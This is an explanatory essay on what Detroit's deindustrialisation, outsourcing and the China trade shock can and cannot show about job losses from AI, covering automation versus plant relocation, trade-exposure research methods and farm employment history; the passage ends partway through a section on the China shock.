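# Detroit, outsourcing and AI: what past job losses can and cannot tell us about future ones

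## What does it mean to compare AI with Detroit or with outsourcing?

People who forecast what artificial intelligence will do to paid work usually reason from earlier job losses, and two episodes come up more than any others. One is the decline of Detroit, the Michigan city at the centre of the American car industry, which lost most of its factory jobs over several decades to some mixture of automation, relocation and foreign competition. The other is outsourcing, in which a firm buys in work that its own employees used to do, often from a country with lower wages. In public argument outsourcing tends to take in the China shock as well, meaning the job losses in rich countries, chiefly from the 1990s to about 2010, that followed the rapid growth of imports from China. (Strictly the two differ. A firm that outsources keeps its customers and moves the work; a firm facing Chinese imports loses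 the customers.)

The outcome that most people fear is technological unemployment, lasting joblessness caused by machines doing work that people were paid to do. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, traces this fear from the Luddites, British textile workers who opposed new machinery in the early nineteenth century, through the personal computers of the early 1980s to the "white-collar offshoring" of the early 2000s.

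### The comparison as people make it

In November 2025 the economist Justin Wolfers told MSNBC that people like him now "feel like Detroit auto workers in the 1970s". Benzinga's *Top Economist Warns White-Collar Workers Are Facing Their 'Detroit Auto Worker' Moment* (2025) reports his argument that the plough, the steam engine and electricity harmed blue-collar workers because they took over physical work. AI takes over cognitive work, he reasons, so this time it harms people who read a lot of material and turn it into plain English for a living. Wolfers wanted a better policy response than Detroit got, but he did not estimate how many jobs would be lost.

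In August 2025 the economist Frey compared AI's threat to cities with earlier industrial decline in *The 1970s gave us industrial decline. A.I. could bring something worse* (2025). New Savanna's *The handwriting's on the wall, reinvent or be destroyed by AI* (2025), a blog post, reprints much of this New York Times essay, including its historical argument. In Frey's account, Detroit and Pittsburgh stumbled because they failed to nurture new industries as the old jobs vanished, and Michigan spent the 1970s and 1980s giving subsidies and tax breaks to the three big carmakers. Boston, by contrast, changed from a port into a manufacturing city and then into a centre of technology and finance. Frey thinks San Francisco, New York and other service capitals could follow either path. He also conceded that there was little evidence at the time of AI taking jobs en masse.

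In *Why AI Could Create More Places Like Youngstown, Ohio*, an opinion piece that Time published in November, Jick and Usher (2026) use Youngstown, a former steel city, in the same way. They call it a symbol of what can happen when "America stands idly by" while markets force an abrupt change on a community.

Commentators have cited the China shock as grounds for both optimism and pessimism about AI. In Apollo (2026), a post from May 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote that AI "is following the same playbook", and he meant it as good news. He recalled that American manufacturing was hit hard after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, but national unemployment stayed low because services, exports and new businesses absorbed much of the blow. A week later Angelo (2026), in *The China shock hollowed out factory towns*, reported that Bhaskar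 Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, draws the opposite lesson. He expects a "wired belt" of emptied offices to join the "Rust Belt" of closed factories.

Forecasts of this kind often include a large number that is easy to misread. Frey writes that 43 per cent of workers in San Jose could see AI transform half or more of their tasks, the units of work that make up a job. This figure measures exposure, which is the share of a worker's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. (In studies of trade, exposure means the growth of competing imports in the worker's industry.) Most technologies replace some of a job's tasks and leave others, so the figure is not a forecast that 43 per cent of these workers will lose their jobs.

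Timothy Taylor, who has edited an economics journal since the late 1980s, writes on his blog, Conversable Economist (2026), that the internet changed many of his tasks but he kept the same job. He checked more articles because he no longer had to walk to the library stacks. Telephone switchboard operators also had high exposure, but machines replaced them outright. This is an example of displacement, which means losing a job because the employer automated, moved or closed down the work, not because of the worker's conduct.

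Chakravorti uses his index to estimate losses as well as exposure. Across 784 occupations, he puts the number of vulnerable American jobs at 9.3 million and the lost income at $200 billion, or $1.5 trillion in an extreme scenario. The range is wide mostly because it depends on how much labour one assumes AI can replace. Brookings researchers note in a review of the field that such research naturally covers occupations that exist today, so it misses new ones. Slok points out that half of the job growth since 1980 came from occupations that did not exist in 1980.

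### The farm comparison and the hot-dog economy

Optimists answer the Detroit comparison with farming, where a much larger loss of work is hardly remembered as a jobs disaster. Farming employed 72 per cent of American workers in 1820 and 2.4 per cent in 2000, according to Olmstead's chapter *Agriculture* in the Historical Statistics of the United States. *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005) gives slightly different figures for the twentieth century, with 41 per cent in 1900, 16 per cent in 1945, 4 per cent in 1970 and 1.9 per cent in 2000. If every lost farm job had left someone permanently idle, most of the country would now be out of work.

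David George, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, uses this history in his May 2026 essay *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*. He accuses people who fear that AI will destroy jobs of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so any work a machine does leaves less for people. The farm figures are sound, although George's firm has billions of dollars in AI companies and would suffer if the public came to see AI as a job-killer, as Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*.

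Simple arithmetic shows why the belief is a fallacy. In *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist much better known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, imagined an economy that makes only hot dogs and buns. A hot dog takes 2 units of labour, a bun takes 1, and 30 units are available. People eat each hot dog in a bun, so the economy makes 10 of each, using 20 units of labour for hot dogs and 10 for buns.

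Now a machine cuts the labour in a hot dog from 2 units to 1. The old output needs only 20 units of labour, which leaves 10 spare, so a third of all jobs would disappear if the amount of work were fixed. But a hot dog in its bun now takes 2 units of labour instead of 3, so 30 units can make 15 of them. If people want 15, everyone still has work, with 15 units of labour in hot dogs and 15 in buns. Hot-dog output has risen by half, but hot-dog employment has fallen from 20 units to 15, and 5 units' worth of people have had to change trades.

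The economist Paul Krugman had earlier used the same two foods, hot dogs and buns, to explain why a shrinking trade can make it seem that the whole economy is losing jobs. In *The Accidental Theorist* (Krugman, 1997), he imagines an economy of 120 million workers in which better technology removes 20 million hot-dog jobs. A journalist tours the globe interviewing executives, officials and labour leaders, and concludes that the world is running out of work. He knows that bun makers have taken on 20 million people and are still hiring, but he assumes that technology will soon destroy those jobs too. Krugman calls this a fallacy of composition, an inference from one part of the economy to the whole. His real example was the United States after 1970, where manufacturing output roughly doubled with slightly fewer workers while employment in services grew by 90 per cent.

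The arithmetic implicitly assumes that people want the extra food. If they want only 12 hot dogs in buns, the economy needs 24 units of labour and the other 6 are idle. The example also assumes that a hot-dog maker can become a bun maker, instantly and at no cost. Finally, it assumes that making buns requires human labour. If machines can make both foods without any, greater demand for food creates no jobs.

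The economist Anton Korinek, quoted by Lichtenberg, describes that last possibility. He says that if artificial general intelligence (an AI system able to do essentially all the cognitive work that people can do) arrives, "labor itself becomes optional for the economy". His claim does not assume a fixed lump of labour. He can accept that human wants are endless and still doubt that employers will hire humans to satisfy them.

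Yudkowsky saw the gap and illustrated it with horses. The car put them out of work for good because, counting the cost of their upkeep, they could no longer do any task more cheaply than a machine. For humans, he deferred to the economist Robin Hanson. In Hanson's model, machines at first raise wages by making workers more productive, but later can replace workers so thoroughly that wages fall as fast as computer prices. Yudkowsky's own guess about eventual mass unemployment was still a "moderately strong 'No'", but for a reason unrelated to the hot dog example. He expected AI to improve itself far past human ability before moderately capable systems had time to crowd people out of the economy.

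The move out of farming was also less steady than its start and end points suggest. Between 1880 and 1910 the American farm population grew from 22 million to 32 million, but its share of the national population fell from 44 to 35 per cent because the rest of the country grew faster. *Milestones in U.S. Farming and Farm Policy* (Effland and Dimitri, 2005) records a price collapse in 1920–21 and widespread farm bankruptcies in the years after. Farm people moved when they had somewhere to go. In the worst of the Depression, from 1931 to 1933, about 750,000 more people moved to farms than left them, whereas more than 15 million left farming between 1945 and 1960, when the postwar economy was expanding.

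Some popular versions of the story get the history wrong. Fortune (2026) reports that the Wall Street strategist Tom Lee credits the flash-freezing of food, invented in the 1920s, with cutting farm labour from 30 or 40 per cent of the workforce to between 2 and 5 per cent. The share had already fallen to 27 per cent by 1920, according to Olmstead's figures.

Whether displaced workers find new jobs is a separate question from how long it takes them. The economist Tyler Cowen replied to Yudkowsky that Britain's industrial machinery got going in the 1770s or 1780s, but workers did not see big wage gains until the 1840s, more than fifty years later. One reader objected that steam power did not spread far beyond textiles, mining and steel until the 1830s, which would make the lag much shorter.

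### How an argument from a past case works

These arguments, whether optimistic or pessimistic, all have the same structure. The forecaster lists features that a new case shares with a past one and infers that the new case will turn out the same way. This inference holds only if the features that produced the old outcome are present again, however many other similarities there are.

Slok names one difference between the shocks, that AI affects cognitive and white-collar work while China affected factory work, and treats them as otherwise similar. That difference may be what most weakens the comparison. By his own account, unemployment stayed low after 2001 partly because the service sector was growing, but a good deal of service work is cognitive work that AI can now do.

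Pessimistic comparisons can fail in the same way. David Autor, one of the three economists who gave the China shock its name, says that AI "will not be, in any sense, a repeat" of it. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘The gains will be substantial’* that Autor expects AI to hit particular job functions, whereas Chinese imports hit particular industries and regions. Those imports were also a pure loss for American manufacturers, because a rival was suddenly charging much less, whereas AI will make many firms more productive. Autor still expects AI to displace workers, but if he is right about geography, the job losses will be less locally concentrated than those that hollowed out factory towns. Chakravorti disagrees, finding the vulnerable jobs concentrated in 14 knowledge-heavy metropolitan areas, from San Jose to Raleigh-Durham.

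### Four outcomes that the comparisons run together

"Another Detroit" can mean at least four things: lower earnings for the workers who lose their jobs, the decline of a town, a fall in wages generally, or lasting unemployment across a nation. Each can happen without the others.

A worker can lose earnings for good without being out of work for long. In Issues in Science and Technology's *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?*, Autor says that displaced people do find other work, but it is unlikely to pay as well because the machine has devalued expertise they had invested in. His examples are taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets, which phones now provide, and translators' command of languages.

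A town can decline while the country around it prospers. Angelo notes that American unemployment stayed fairly low outside major downturns but was persistently higher in manufacturing-heavy cities such as Detroit. When workers lose their wages, local restaurants, shops and transit also lose customers. Frey worries that losing knowledge jobs could hurt these businesses more, because knowledge jobs pay much better than assembly-line jobs did and so support more local spending.

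Wages can fall across a whole economy while nearly everyone stays employed. This happens late in Hanson's model if people accept whatever pay keeps them cheaper than a machine. Lasting national unemployment occurs only if, for many people, there is no job at a wage that an employer would pay and they could live on, as happened with the horses.

Detroit is good evidence about lost earnings and the decline of a town, but poor evidence about general wages or national unemployment, because its workers were a small part of a country that kept hiring elsewhere. The farm figures show that a nation can lose nearly all its farm jobs and keep its people in work, but they don't show what a farmhand who left the land in 1950 earned in his next job, or what became of the county he left. Wolfers and George could therefore agree on every historical fact and still seem to disagree.

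George's example of travel agents has the same flaw. Agency payrolls are about half what they were in 2000. He concludes that the former agents found other work, because the employed share of the population, adjusted for ageing, is about the same as it was then. He adds that weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 to 99 per cent of the average. But the employment figure covers the entire country and the earnings figure covers only people still in the trade, so neither shows what happened to the agents who left.

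### What to ask of each episode

The assumptions behind the hot-dog economy suggest questions to ask about Detroit, the China shock and AI. One is which skills the machine or the foreign worker replaced, and which ones employers still had to pay people for. Another is how easily displaced workers could move to a different trade or town, and at what pay. Their ability to move depends heavily on how fast the jobs disappear. The farm share of employment took a century to fall from 38 per cent to 2.4 per cent, while Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks half of entry-level white-collar roles could go within a year and a half. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, divides the debate partly by speed, between an "alarmed" camp that expects AI to replace much white-collar labour over roughly a decade and a "patient" camp that expects this to take several decades or longer.

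The next point of comparison is demand, meaning how much more of the product people bought when it became cheaper. The last is the labour pool, the total supply of workers, human or artificial, able to do a given kind of work. Chinese factory workers could undercut an American furniture maker, but they could not compete from Guangdong for his next job at an American hospital. Slok's optimism depends on AI also leaving displaced workers other jobs to move into, and Korinek warns that a sufficiently general system would not.

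## What caused Detroit's decline, and how much of it was automation?

Detroit had been shrinking for about twenty years by the 1970s, the decade Wolfers had in mind when he compared economists with the city's car workers. It had more than 1.8 million people in 1950, according to the broadcaster Michigan Public (2021), and no census since has counted as many. City Population's census table, *Detroit*, gives 1,028,067 for 1990, 951,232 for 2000, 713,956 for 2010 and 639,471 for 2020. Mike Duggan, then the mayor, disputed the 2020 count because the census had found 254,000 occupied households while the electricity company was billing nearly 280,000. Even with those extra homes, the city would have had well under half its 1950 population. It has since begun to grow slightly, adding about 5,000 people in 2025, according to the City of Detroit's *New Census data shows Detroit continues population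 growth as housing investment rises* (2026).

The metropolitan area grew while the city shrank. New Geography's *The Evolving Urban Form* reports that the area's population rose by 40 per cent between 1950 and 1970, to more than 4.3 million, peaked at 4.45 million in 2000 and was still 4.275 million in 2015. By these figures, the city held about three-fifths of the region's people in 1950 and about a fifth in 2000. If the city had kept its 1950 share, it would have had about 2.6 million residents in 2000, far more than it ever had.

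Jobs left the city early too. Detroit lost 140,000 jobs between 1947 and 1963, the historian Thomas Sugrue told the Associated Press (History News Network, *Tom Sugrue, Kevin Boyle, and Daniel Okrent on the Decline and Fall*). By the mid-1960s the number of factory production workers had fallen by 47 per cent in the city and risen by 31 per cent in the suburbs, according to MotorCities, a heritage organisation for Michigan's car industry. In 2010 the only significant carmakers left in the city employed 11,600 people there.

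### Where the plants went

The three companies that dominated the industry, General Motors (GM), Ford and Chrysler, spent $5.9 billion on new production facilities across the country between 1947 and 1958. They and their suppliers built about 25 new plants in metropolitan Detroit in the postwar years, all in the suburbs. Between 1950 and 1956, 124 smaller car and parts firms also set up in the suburbs, 55 of them by moving out of the city.

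Detroit declined partly because factories had come to need a lot of land, and by the Second World War the city had almost none vacant. Vital City's *Avoiding the Jetsons Fallacy* explains that steam-powered factories were built upwards, near the canals and railways that brought their coal. Electric power and conveyor belts let companies spread production over one vast floor, and lorries let them build on cheap farmland. Costs mattered as well. Battista's *Deindustrialization of Detroit* argues from census wage data and union archives that carmakers left in search of lower wages and taxes.

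Battista (2022), in *A New Timeline for Deindustrialization*, had earlier tried to date the departure by mapping the three companies' plants from 1940 to 1980. GM had four plants in the city in 1940 and two in 1948, then added two by the mid-1950s. The share of its plants outside the city rose from 89 per cent in 1940 to 93 per cent in 1960 and then stayed level. This is good evidence that nothing new began in 1970. It is thin evidence of an exodus in the 1940s, because it turns on a couple of plants and gives a small parts works the same weight as a giant assembly plant. (Battista asked all three companies' archives for better data and got no reply.)

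His evidence on investment is stronger. In 1964 GM announced a $2 billion programme to build four new plants and expand 35 others. None of the new plants and only two of the expansions were in the Detroit area. In 1962 an official told the United Auto Workers (UAW), the car workers' union, that five other states together made more cars than Michigan. According to MotorCities, some of the jobs that left the city went to its suburbs, but most went to other states and to Canada.

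### The engine line at the Rouge

Carmakers were automating in the same years, often in the same new buildings, which makes the two causes hard to separate. The clearest case is the Rouge, Ford's enormous complex in Dearborn, just outside Detroit. In 1950 it made every engine for Ford and Mercury cars. By 1954 Ford had moved this work to a new, highly automated plant near Cleveland, Ohio, where 41 workers could produce 154 engines an hour, a rate that had taken 117 workers at the Rouge.

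Dearborn lost 117 jobs on this line. Machines replaced 76 of them, since Ford needed that many fewer people to make the same number of engines, and the other 41 moved to Ohio. Automation therefore accounts for about 65 per cent of the loss and relocation for about 35 per cent.

No one has made the same calculation for the whole Rouge, and the result for a line that Ford had rebuilt from scratch probably overstates the role of machines across the complex. The Rouge employed 85,000 people in 1945, 54,000 in 1954 and 30,000 in 1960. *Jobs and Unemployment*, part of Rise Up Detroit's history of the city's Black freedom struggle, attributes the whole decline to automation, whereas MotorCities attributes much of it to automation and dispersal together. The only direct count is Rise Up Detroit's figure of 4,185 jobs that Ford eliminated through automation between 1951 and 1953. Even if all of those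 jobs were at the Rouge, they make up less than 14 per cent of the 31,000 it lost between 1945 and 1954. But the count covers only a few of those years, so automation's true share could be much higher.

Output figures do not isolate the effect of automation either. Production fell by 30 per cent in the first year of the 1957–58 recession and recovered fully by the mid-1960s, but employment never returned to its earlier level in Detroit or its suburbs. Automation caused some of that gap, and the movement of production to other states caused some. Cars were also becoming more complicated, which added work, and the new machines needed skilled people to build and maintain them. Automation destroyed many of Detroit's factory jobs, possibly most of them in some departments, but there is no reliable figure for its share of the total job losses.

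Automation does not always shrink the local economy. Case Western Reserve University's *When computers took over factory floor* describes research by the economist Clingingsmith on a later technology, computer-controlled machine tools. These tools raised productivity without net job losses in the areas they affected, partly because metalworkers moved into plastics, wood products and trade. Many of Detroit's displaced workers had a harder time finding new work because the new factory jobs were in places where they could not easily live.

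### Why the losses stopped at the city limits

Sugrue (2005), in *The Origins of the Urban Crisis*, traces Detroit's poverty to the 1940s and 1950s, when employers were already leaving and Black residents faced discrimination in both hiring and housing. He rejects the common view that the social programmes and racial conflicts of the 1960s ruined the city. When a plant moved to the suburbs, Black workers were often unable to move after it, although white workers usually could. Lenders restricted mortgages and home-improvement loans in the city, while state and federal governments subsidised the motorways and suburban houses that drew people out of it.

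Black workers also held many of the jobs that went first. The engine and foundry units that Ford moved out of the Rouge employed many of them, and the units' militant leaders often clashed with both the company and the national union.

Detroit was already in decline before the riot of July 1967, although people often date the city's collapse to it. The city had been losing people since the 1950s and had already lost the 140,000 jobs that Sugrue reports. The riot did speed up the departure of white residents, but Thompson, in *Whose Detroit?*, a history of the city's politics in the 1960s and 1970s, also denies that the unrest made the city's decline inevitable. People kept leaving long afterwards. Brookings' *Detroit in Focus* (2003) found that the city lost a fifth of its population between 1980 and 2000, including more than 100,000 white residents in the 1990s, while jobs kept moving outwards.

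Writers who use Detroit as a warning tend to treat the city and the car industry as the same thing. In *Silicon Valley is the Detroit of the Future*, Hyman (2023) predicts that the Bay Area will fall as Detroit did. Brian Weatherson, a reader, replied that Hyman uses "Detroit" to mean two different things. The city suffered capital flight and decay, but its suburbs, including Ford's home town of Dearborn, mostly did not, and the places just north of Eight Mile Road, the city's northern boundary, grew rich.

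The population figures support him. Detroit lost residents fastest relative to its neighbours when the American car industry was strong and the region was growing quickly. The region stopped growing only after 1970, roughly when the industry's troubles began. *When Did Deindustrialization Start? (2025)*, a paper in the Journal of Urban History, argues more generally that the start date of the Rust Belt's industrial decline depends on the scale at which one studies it. At least two changes contributed to Detroit's decline, as the car industry stopped adding jobs in its home region and the city lost residents and tax base to its suburbs. Automation contributed to the first change, but it does little to explain why the second followed the city limits.

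### The case that Detroit had too little competition

Some economists think the whole region declined because its companies and unions were complacent. Eight states, including Michigan, had 51 per cent of American manufacturing jobs in 1950 and 33 per cent in 2000. Alder, Lagakos and Ohanian (2023), in *Labor Market Conflict and the Decline of the Rust Belt*, attribute about half of this fall to conflict between firms and unions. A typical Rust Belt manufacturing industry had a major strike or lockout in roughly one year out of five, compared with fewer than one in thirty for manufacturing elsewhere. Until 1980, its workers also earned 12 to 16 per cent more than manufacturing workers elsewhere.

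In their model, a union demands a share of a firm's profits without knowing how good a year the firm is having. If it asks for too much, the firm refuses and the workers strike. Whether the firm pays or endures the strike, it keeps less profit. Because it invests a fixed fraction of what it keeps, its productivity grows more slowly than that of firms in other regions. Customers gradually switch to cheaper goods from those regions, and jobs move there too. When the model is fitted to the data, labour conflict alone produces a fall of about 9 of the actual 18 percentage points, and foreign competition alone produces about 1.

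The timing fits well. The number of major stoppages fell by almost 90 per cent between 1979 and 1986, and the region's share of jobs, which had fallen about 16 percentage points by 1985, fell only 2 more by 2000. But the causation may have run backwards, with unions striking more where they could see jobs disappearing. To check this, Alder and colleagues looked at strikes from 1927 to 1934 and found that these also went with slower job growth after 1950. That makes reverse causation less likely, though an industry prone to strikes in 1930 may have had other lasting problems too.

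In this explanation, the Rust Belt lost jobs because its firms raised productivity too slowly, which is nearly the opposite of the automation story. Ohanian and his co-authors wrote in an earlier policy paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis that firms facing almost no competition for customers or labour had little incentive to innovate. Alder and colleagues cite one economist, Yoon, who argued in 2017 that rapid technological change caused the decline instead. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a company can need fewer workers per car every year and still lose sales to a rival that is cutting faster. Labour conflict also caused some of the automation, since many Rust Belt firms bought machines to escape it.

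However, the model cannot explain why jobs left the Detroit area for other parts of the Rust Belt. When Ford moved engine work from Dearborn to Cleveland, the Rust Belt's share of jobs did not change, because Ohio is also in the Rust Belt. Leaving the city also did not free carmakers from the union. The UAW kept virtually all production workers at the three big companies unionised, even when those companies tried moving to the South.

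### Imports, oil and the bankruptcy

Japanese competition and higher oil prices, which helped sell small cars, came late in Detroit's decline. In the model of Alder and colleagues, imports have virtually no effect on Rust Belt employment until the mid-1970s, and most of the job losses they cause come in the 1980s and 1990s. Even then, foreign rivals were only part of the problem. MotorCities describes the loss of sales to Volkswagen and later to Asian carmakers as a major challenge for Detroit's companies, but when about 4,500 workers at GM's Fleetwood plant lost their jobs in 1987, the work went to Texas.

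The city government lost tax revenue as businesses and residents moved outside the city limits. Battista points out that factories in Dearborn and Hamtramck, which are separate municipalities, paid Detroit no tax. According to History News Network, the residents who left were better off on average than those who stayed, so the city had less to tax and a greater need for services. Its schools and infrastructure aged, and more businesses left for the suburbs.

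Detroit filed for bankruptcy in July 2013 with debts of $18 billion, according to SuperSummary's study guide to Sugrue's *The Origins of the Urban Crisis*. It was the largest municipal bankruptcy in American history, and the encyclopedia article *Decline of Detroit* dates the city's exit to December 2014. A federal bailout in 2009 had helped GM recover from its own crisis, but it did not keep the city out of bankruptcy. According to BridgeDetroit's *As Detroit's population keeps falling, how did we get here?*, more than 120,000 properties have gone to auction since 2010 because of tax foreclosures.

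### What kind of precedent Detroit is

Detroit is a useful precedent for places that depend on one industry for decades. Davis, a historian of the city, found that cars, parts and bodies made up 57 per cent of its manufactures in 1927, when its banking and commerce were still "relatively insignificant" for so large a city. According to a Michigan Public (2014) commentary on Sugrue's book, other cities deliberately diversified during the Second World War, but Detroit's leaders decided against it because they expected huge demand for cars afterwards. Specialisation left the region with little else that was growing when carmakers stopped hiring, though it does not explain everything, since the suburbs relied on the same industry and fared much better.

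Detroit is a poor precedent for a technology that affects the whole economy at once. Battista imagines a stamping plant that moves from Detroit to Huntsville, Alabama, with its 100 jobs. Detroit loses those jobs, but the total number in the country stays the same. Much of what happened to Detroit was relocation like this. If AI took over a task in every city at the same time, the lost jobs would not move to another city.

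New York is a standard example of a city that recovered. It nearly went bankrupt in 1975, and two years later its average wages were slightly below Detroit's. When Frey wrote *How 21st-Century Cities Can Avoid the Fate of 20th-Century Detroit* for Scientific American, after Detroit's 2013 bankruptcy, Detroit's average wages were less than 60 per cent of New York's. Both cities had adopted computers, but in Frey's account Detroit used them and industrial robots to replace factory labour, while New York created new jobs in professional services, programming and software engineering. He credits New York's recovery largely to skilled people who could move into new kinds of work, and to the city's ability to attract more of them. He gives a similar account of Boston.

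That explanation probably gives city leaders too much credit. Economists Glaeser and Ponzetto, whose work Alder and colleagues summarise, have suggested that falling transport costs hurt regions whose industries had depended on being close to their customers. If so, part of New York's advantage came from the industries it already had, such as finance. A mayor of Detroit in 1955 could have courted new industries, but he could not have created a financial industry like New York's.

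### Do office cities also depend on one kind of work?

Frey warned in 2025 that the cities that recovered may be underestimating AI, as manufacturing towns underestimated earlier technology. The warning may apply even to New York, which has many industries where Detroit had cars, because office cities may also depend on a single kind of work.

Frey has a better case if we compare tasks rather than industries. Banks, law firms, advertising agencies and software companies sell to different customers, and a foreign rival that ruined one of them would leave the others standing, so by industry his claim seems wrong. But people in all these businesses spend much of their day reading, writing, analysing and checking documents. Having many industries therefore protects a city against the failure of one product, but much less against a machine that can do the tasks those industries share.

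In a similar shift from the 1980s onwards, software and cheaper workers abroad replaced large numbers of typists and bookkeepers in downtown offices, according to Vital City. Almost every office industry had relied on their work, yet New York pulled far ahead of Detroit during the same decades. A city can therefore lose a whole category of office work and still prosper if it can expand into other work.

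It would be much less certain to have such work this time. In his Scientific American essay, Frey expected the next generation of computers to replace mainly low-paid, low-skilled workers, and his examples of promising new occupations included data scientists and iPhone software developers. By 2025 he was worried about knowledge workers in San Jose. Vital City expects successful downtowns to house the rich and attract tourists, with service workers commuting in from cheaper places. That might keep a city centre from emptying as Detroit's did, but the rich residents would still need an income that AI had not taken away.

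Factory work left the Detroit region, but a good deal of its office and engineering work stayed. Readers who replied to Hyman pointed out that the three big carmakers moved much of their manufacturing to other states but kept their headquarters in or near Detroit, and that Toyota and Hyundai have put engineering centres near Ann Arbor, to the west. The work that stayed probably helped the suburbs to remain prosperous. Frey fears that AI will take that office and engineering work, a loss the region has never faced.

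## What did Chinese import competition do to workers and towns, and would AI do the same?

Economists have a much firmer estimate of how Chinese imports affected American factory work than of how machines affected Detroit. This is largely because David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found a way to compare hundreds of local economies that faced very different amounts of Chinese competition.

National figures alone prove little about how Chinese imports affected factory jobs. Autor, Dorn and Hanson reported in *The China Syndrome* (2013) that Chinese goods rose from 0.6 per cent of American spending on goods in 1991 to 4.6 per cent in 2007. Over the same period, the share of working-age Americans with a factory job fell by a third, from 12.6 to 8.4 per cent. But the country also went through two recessions in those years, and its factories kept buying new machines. One set of national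 figures a year is not enough to separate the effects of these causes.

### How the researchers isolated China's part

The researchers divided the United States into small economies called commuting zones, groups of counties within which most people both live and work. Chinese competition hit some zones hard and barely touched others, depending on what the local factories made.

A zone's exposure is a weighted sum over its industries. In the team's later papers, each industry adds the following amount:

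(share of the zone's workers in the industry in 2000) × (rise in US imports from China in that industry, 2000–2007 ÷ US purchases of the industry's goods in 1991)

Purchases are what American plants shipped, plus imports, minus exports. The researchers use the 1991 figure because Chinese competition might already have changed the size of the market by 2000.

In an invented zone, 10 per cent of workers make furniture and 5 per cent make toys. If Chinese imports grow by the equivalent of 30 per cent of the furniture market and 60 per cent of the toy market, the zone's exposure is 0.10 × 30 + 0.05 × 60, or 6 points. A second zone also has 15 per cent of its workers in factories, but they make aircraft parts, and Chinese imports grow by only 2 per cent of that market, so its exposure is 0.3 points. In the real data, a zone's overall dependence on manufacturing explains only about a quarter of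 the variation in exposure. Most of the rest comes from which goods the zone made.

Imports from China can also rise for reasons unrelated to China. During a housing boom, Americans buy more furniture, which may raise both Chinese imports and employment in American furniture plants, so the imports look harmless. If an American industry declines for its own reasons and imports replace its output, Chinese competition can appear to have caused the job losses.

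To deal with both problems, the researchers predict each zone's exposure from Chinese sales of the same goods to eight other rich countries: Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland. If sales of Chinese toys are rising in Denmark and Japan as well as the United States, the cause is probably in China. China's market reforms had brought more than 150 million people from the countryside to the cities, and joining the World Trade Organization gave it easier access to foreign markets. The method assumes that demand did not shift in the same way in all the rich countries at once. The researchers got similar results with other measures that depend less on this assumption.

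The design measures how much worse an exposed zone did than a less exposed one, so it cannot measure any effect that trade with China had on every zone equally, such as making shoes cheaper. This limitation becomes important for AI.

### A quarter of the lost factory jobs

Between 2000 and 2007, a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure to Chinese imports lost an extra 4.5 per cent of its factory jobs compared with a zone at the 25th percentile. In the more exposed zone, the share of residents in work fell by an extra 0.8 percentage points and average weekly earnings by an extra 0.8 per cent. Many people ended up on disability benefit, which most recipients keep until they retire or die. In the exposed zones, the extra spending on disability insurance was more than thirty times the extra spending on Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for people who lose their jobs to foreign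 trade.

Nationally, the team attributes about a quarter of the fall in factory employment to China. In a later essay, *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025) put the loss between 2000 and 2007 at 1.5 to 2 million factory jobs. Some press figures are larger. Rogelberg, for instance, attributes 59.3 per cent of the factory jobs lost between 2001 and 2019 to China, but that figure covers a period eleven years longer and is not the team's estimate. Even the team's lower figure needs an extra assumption, because a national total built from local comparisons leaves out any effect common to all zones.

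One dispute concerns exports. If China had spent its new income on foreign goods, it would have created jobs in American exporting regions to offset the losses elsewhere. Instead, China ran an average surplus of 5 per cent of its GDP in the 2000s, and the United States ran a deficit of about the same size. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that fits this account. Germany and Switzerland, which sold much more to China as its economy grew, lost fewer factory jobs than the United States and Britain.

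Another dispute is whether cheap Chinese components helped American businesses to grow and hire, as Slok argues. Something like this happened in Japan, where areas whose industries imported more from China gained jobs. But studies of the United States found roughly no change in employment in industries that bought from the sectors facing Chinese competition, and clear job losses in industries that sold to those sectors. American shoppers did pay lower prices, which may have offset some of the lost earnings.

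Some companies that cut factory jobs also added other kinds of jobs. Bloom and colleagues, whose work Autor and colleagues summarise, found that 40 per cent of the shift from manufacturing to other work happened within firms. Much of the production that these firms cut was in low-wage parts of the South, while they added designers, managers and marketing staff in richer, better-educated cities. The new jobs made the national loss of jobs smaller than the loss of factory jobs, but they mostly went to other people and so did little for the factory workers.

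### Robots as a rival cause

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) applied a similar method to industrial robots. They calculated each zone's exposure from how far robotics had progressed in each industry and how many local people worked in that industry. In an earlier draft, they estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of people in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25 to 0.5 per cent. A summary of the research puts the effect at 5.6 fewer people in work for each new robot in a local labour market.

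Acemoglu and Restrepo find that robots had a separate effect from Chinese imports, and a zone's exposure to one is only weakly related to its exposure to the other. The zones with the most robots had followed much the same path as other zones before 1990, which makes it less likely that their losses just continued an earlier decline.

However, the estimate covers only industrial robots, not computers, machine tools or the kind of equipment Ford installed in Cleveland in the 1950s. We therefore cannot subtract the quarter attributed to Chinese imports from the total fall in factory jobs and assume that automation caused the rest.

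### The towns got their jobs back, but the workers did not

Most early research on the China shock used data ending in 2007, too soon to show whether the damage would last. For their 2025 study, Autor and colleagues linked payroll records from 43 states to census and tax data to follow both places and individual people from 2000 to 2019. They report effects for a zone whose exposure to Chinese imports was one standard deviation above average. More than a third of factory workers faced a shock at least that large.

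Compared with an average zone, such a zone had lost factory jobs equal to 0.8 per cent of its original working-age population by 2010. By 2019 the loss had reached 1.4 per cent, or about one factory job in seven. Growth in other jobs offset only about 60 per cent of the loss in the first decade. But by 2019 the zone had gained other jobs equal to 3.5 per cent of its original working-age population, more than twice the number of factory jobs it had lost.

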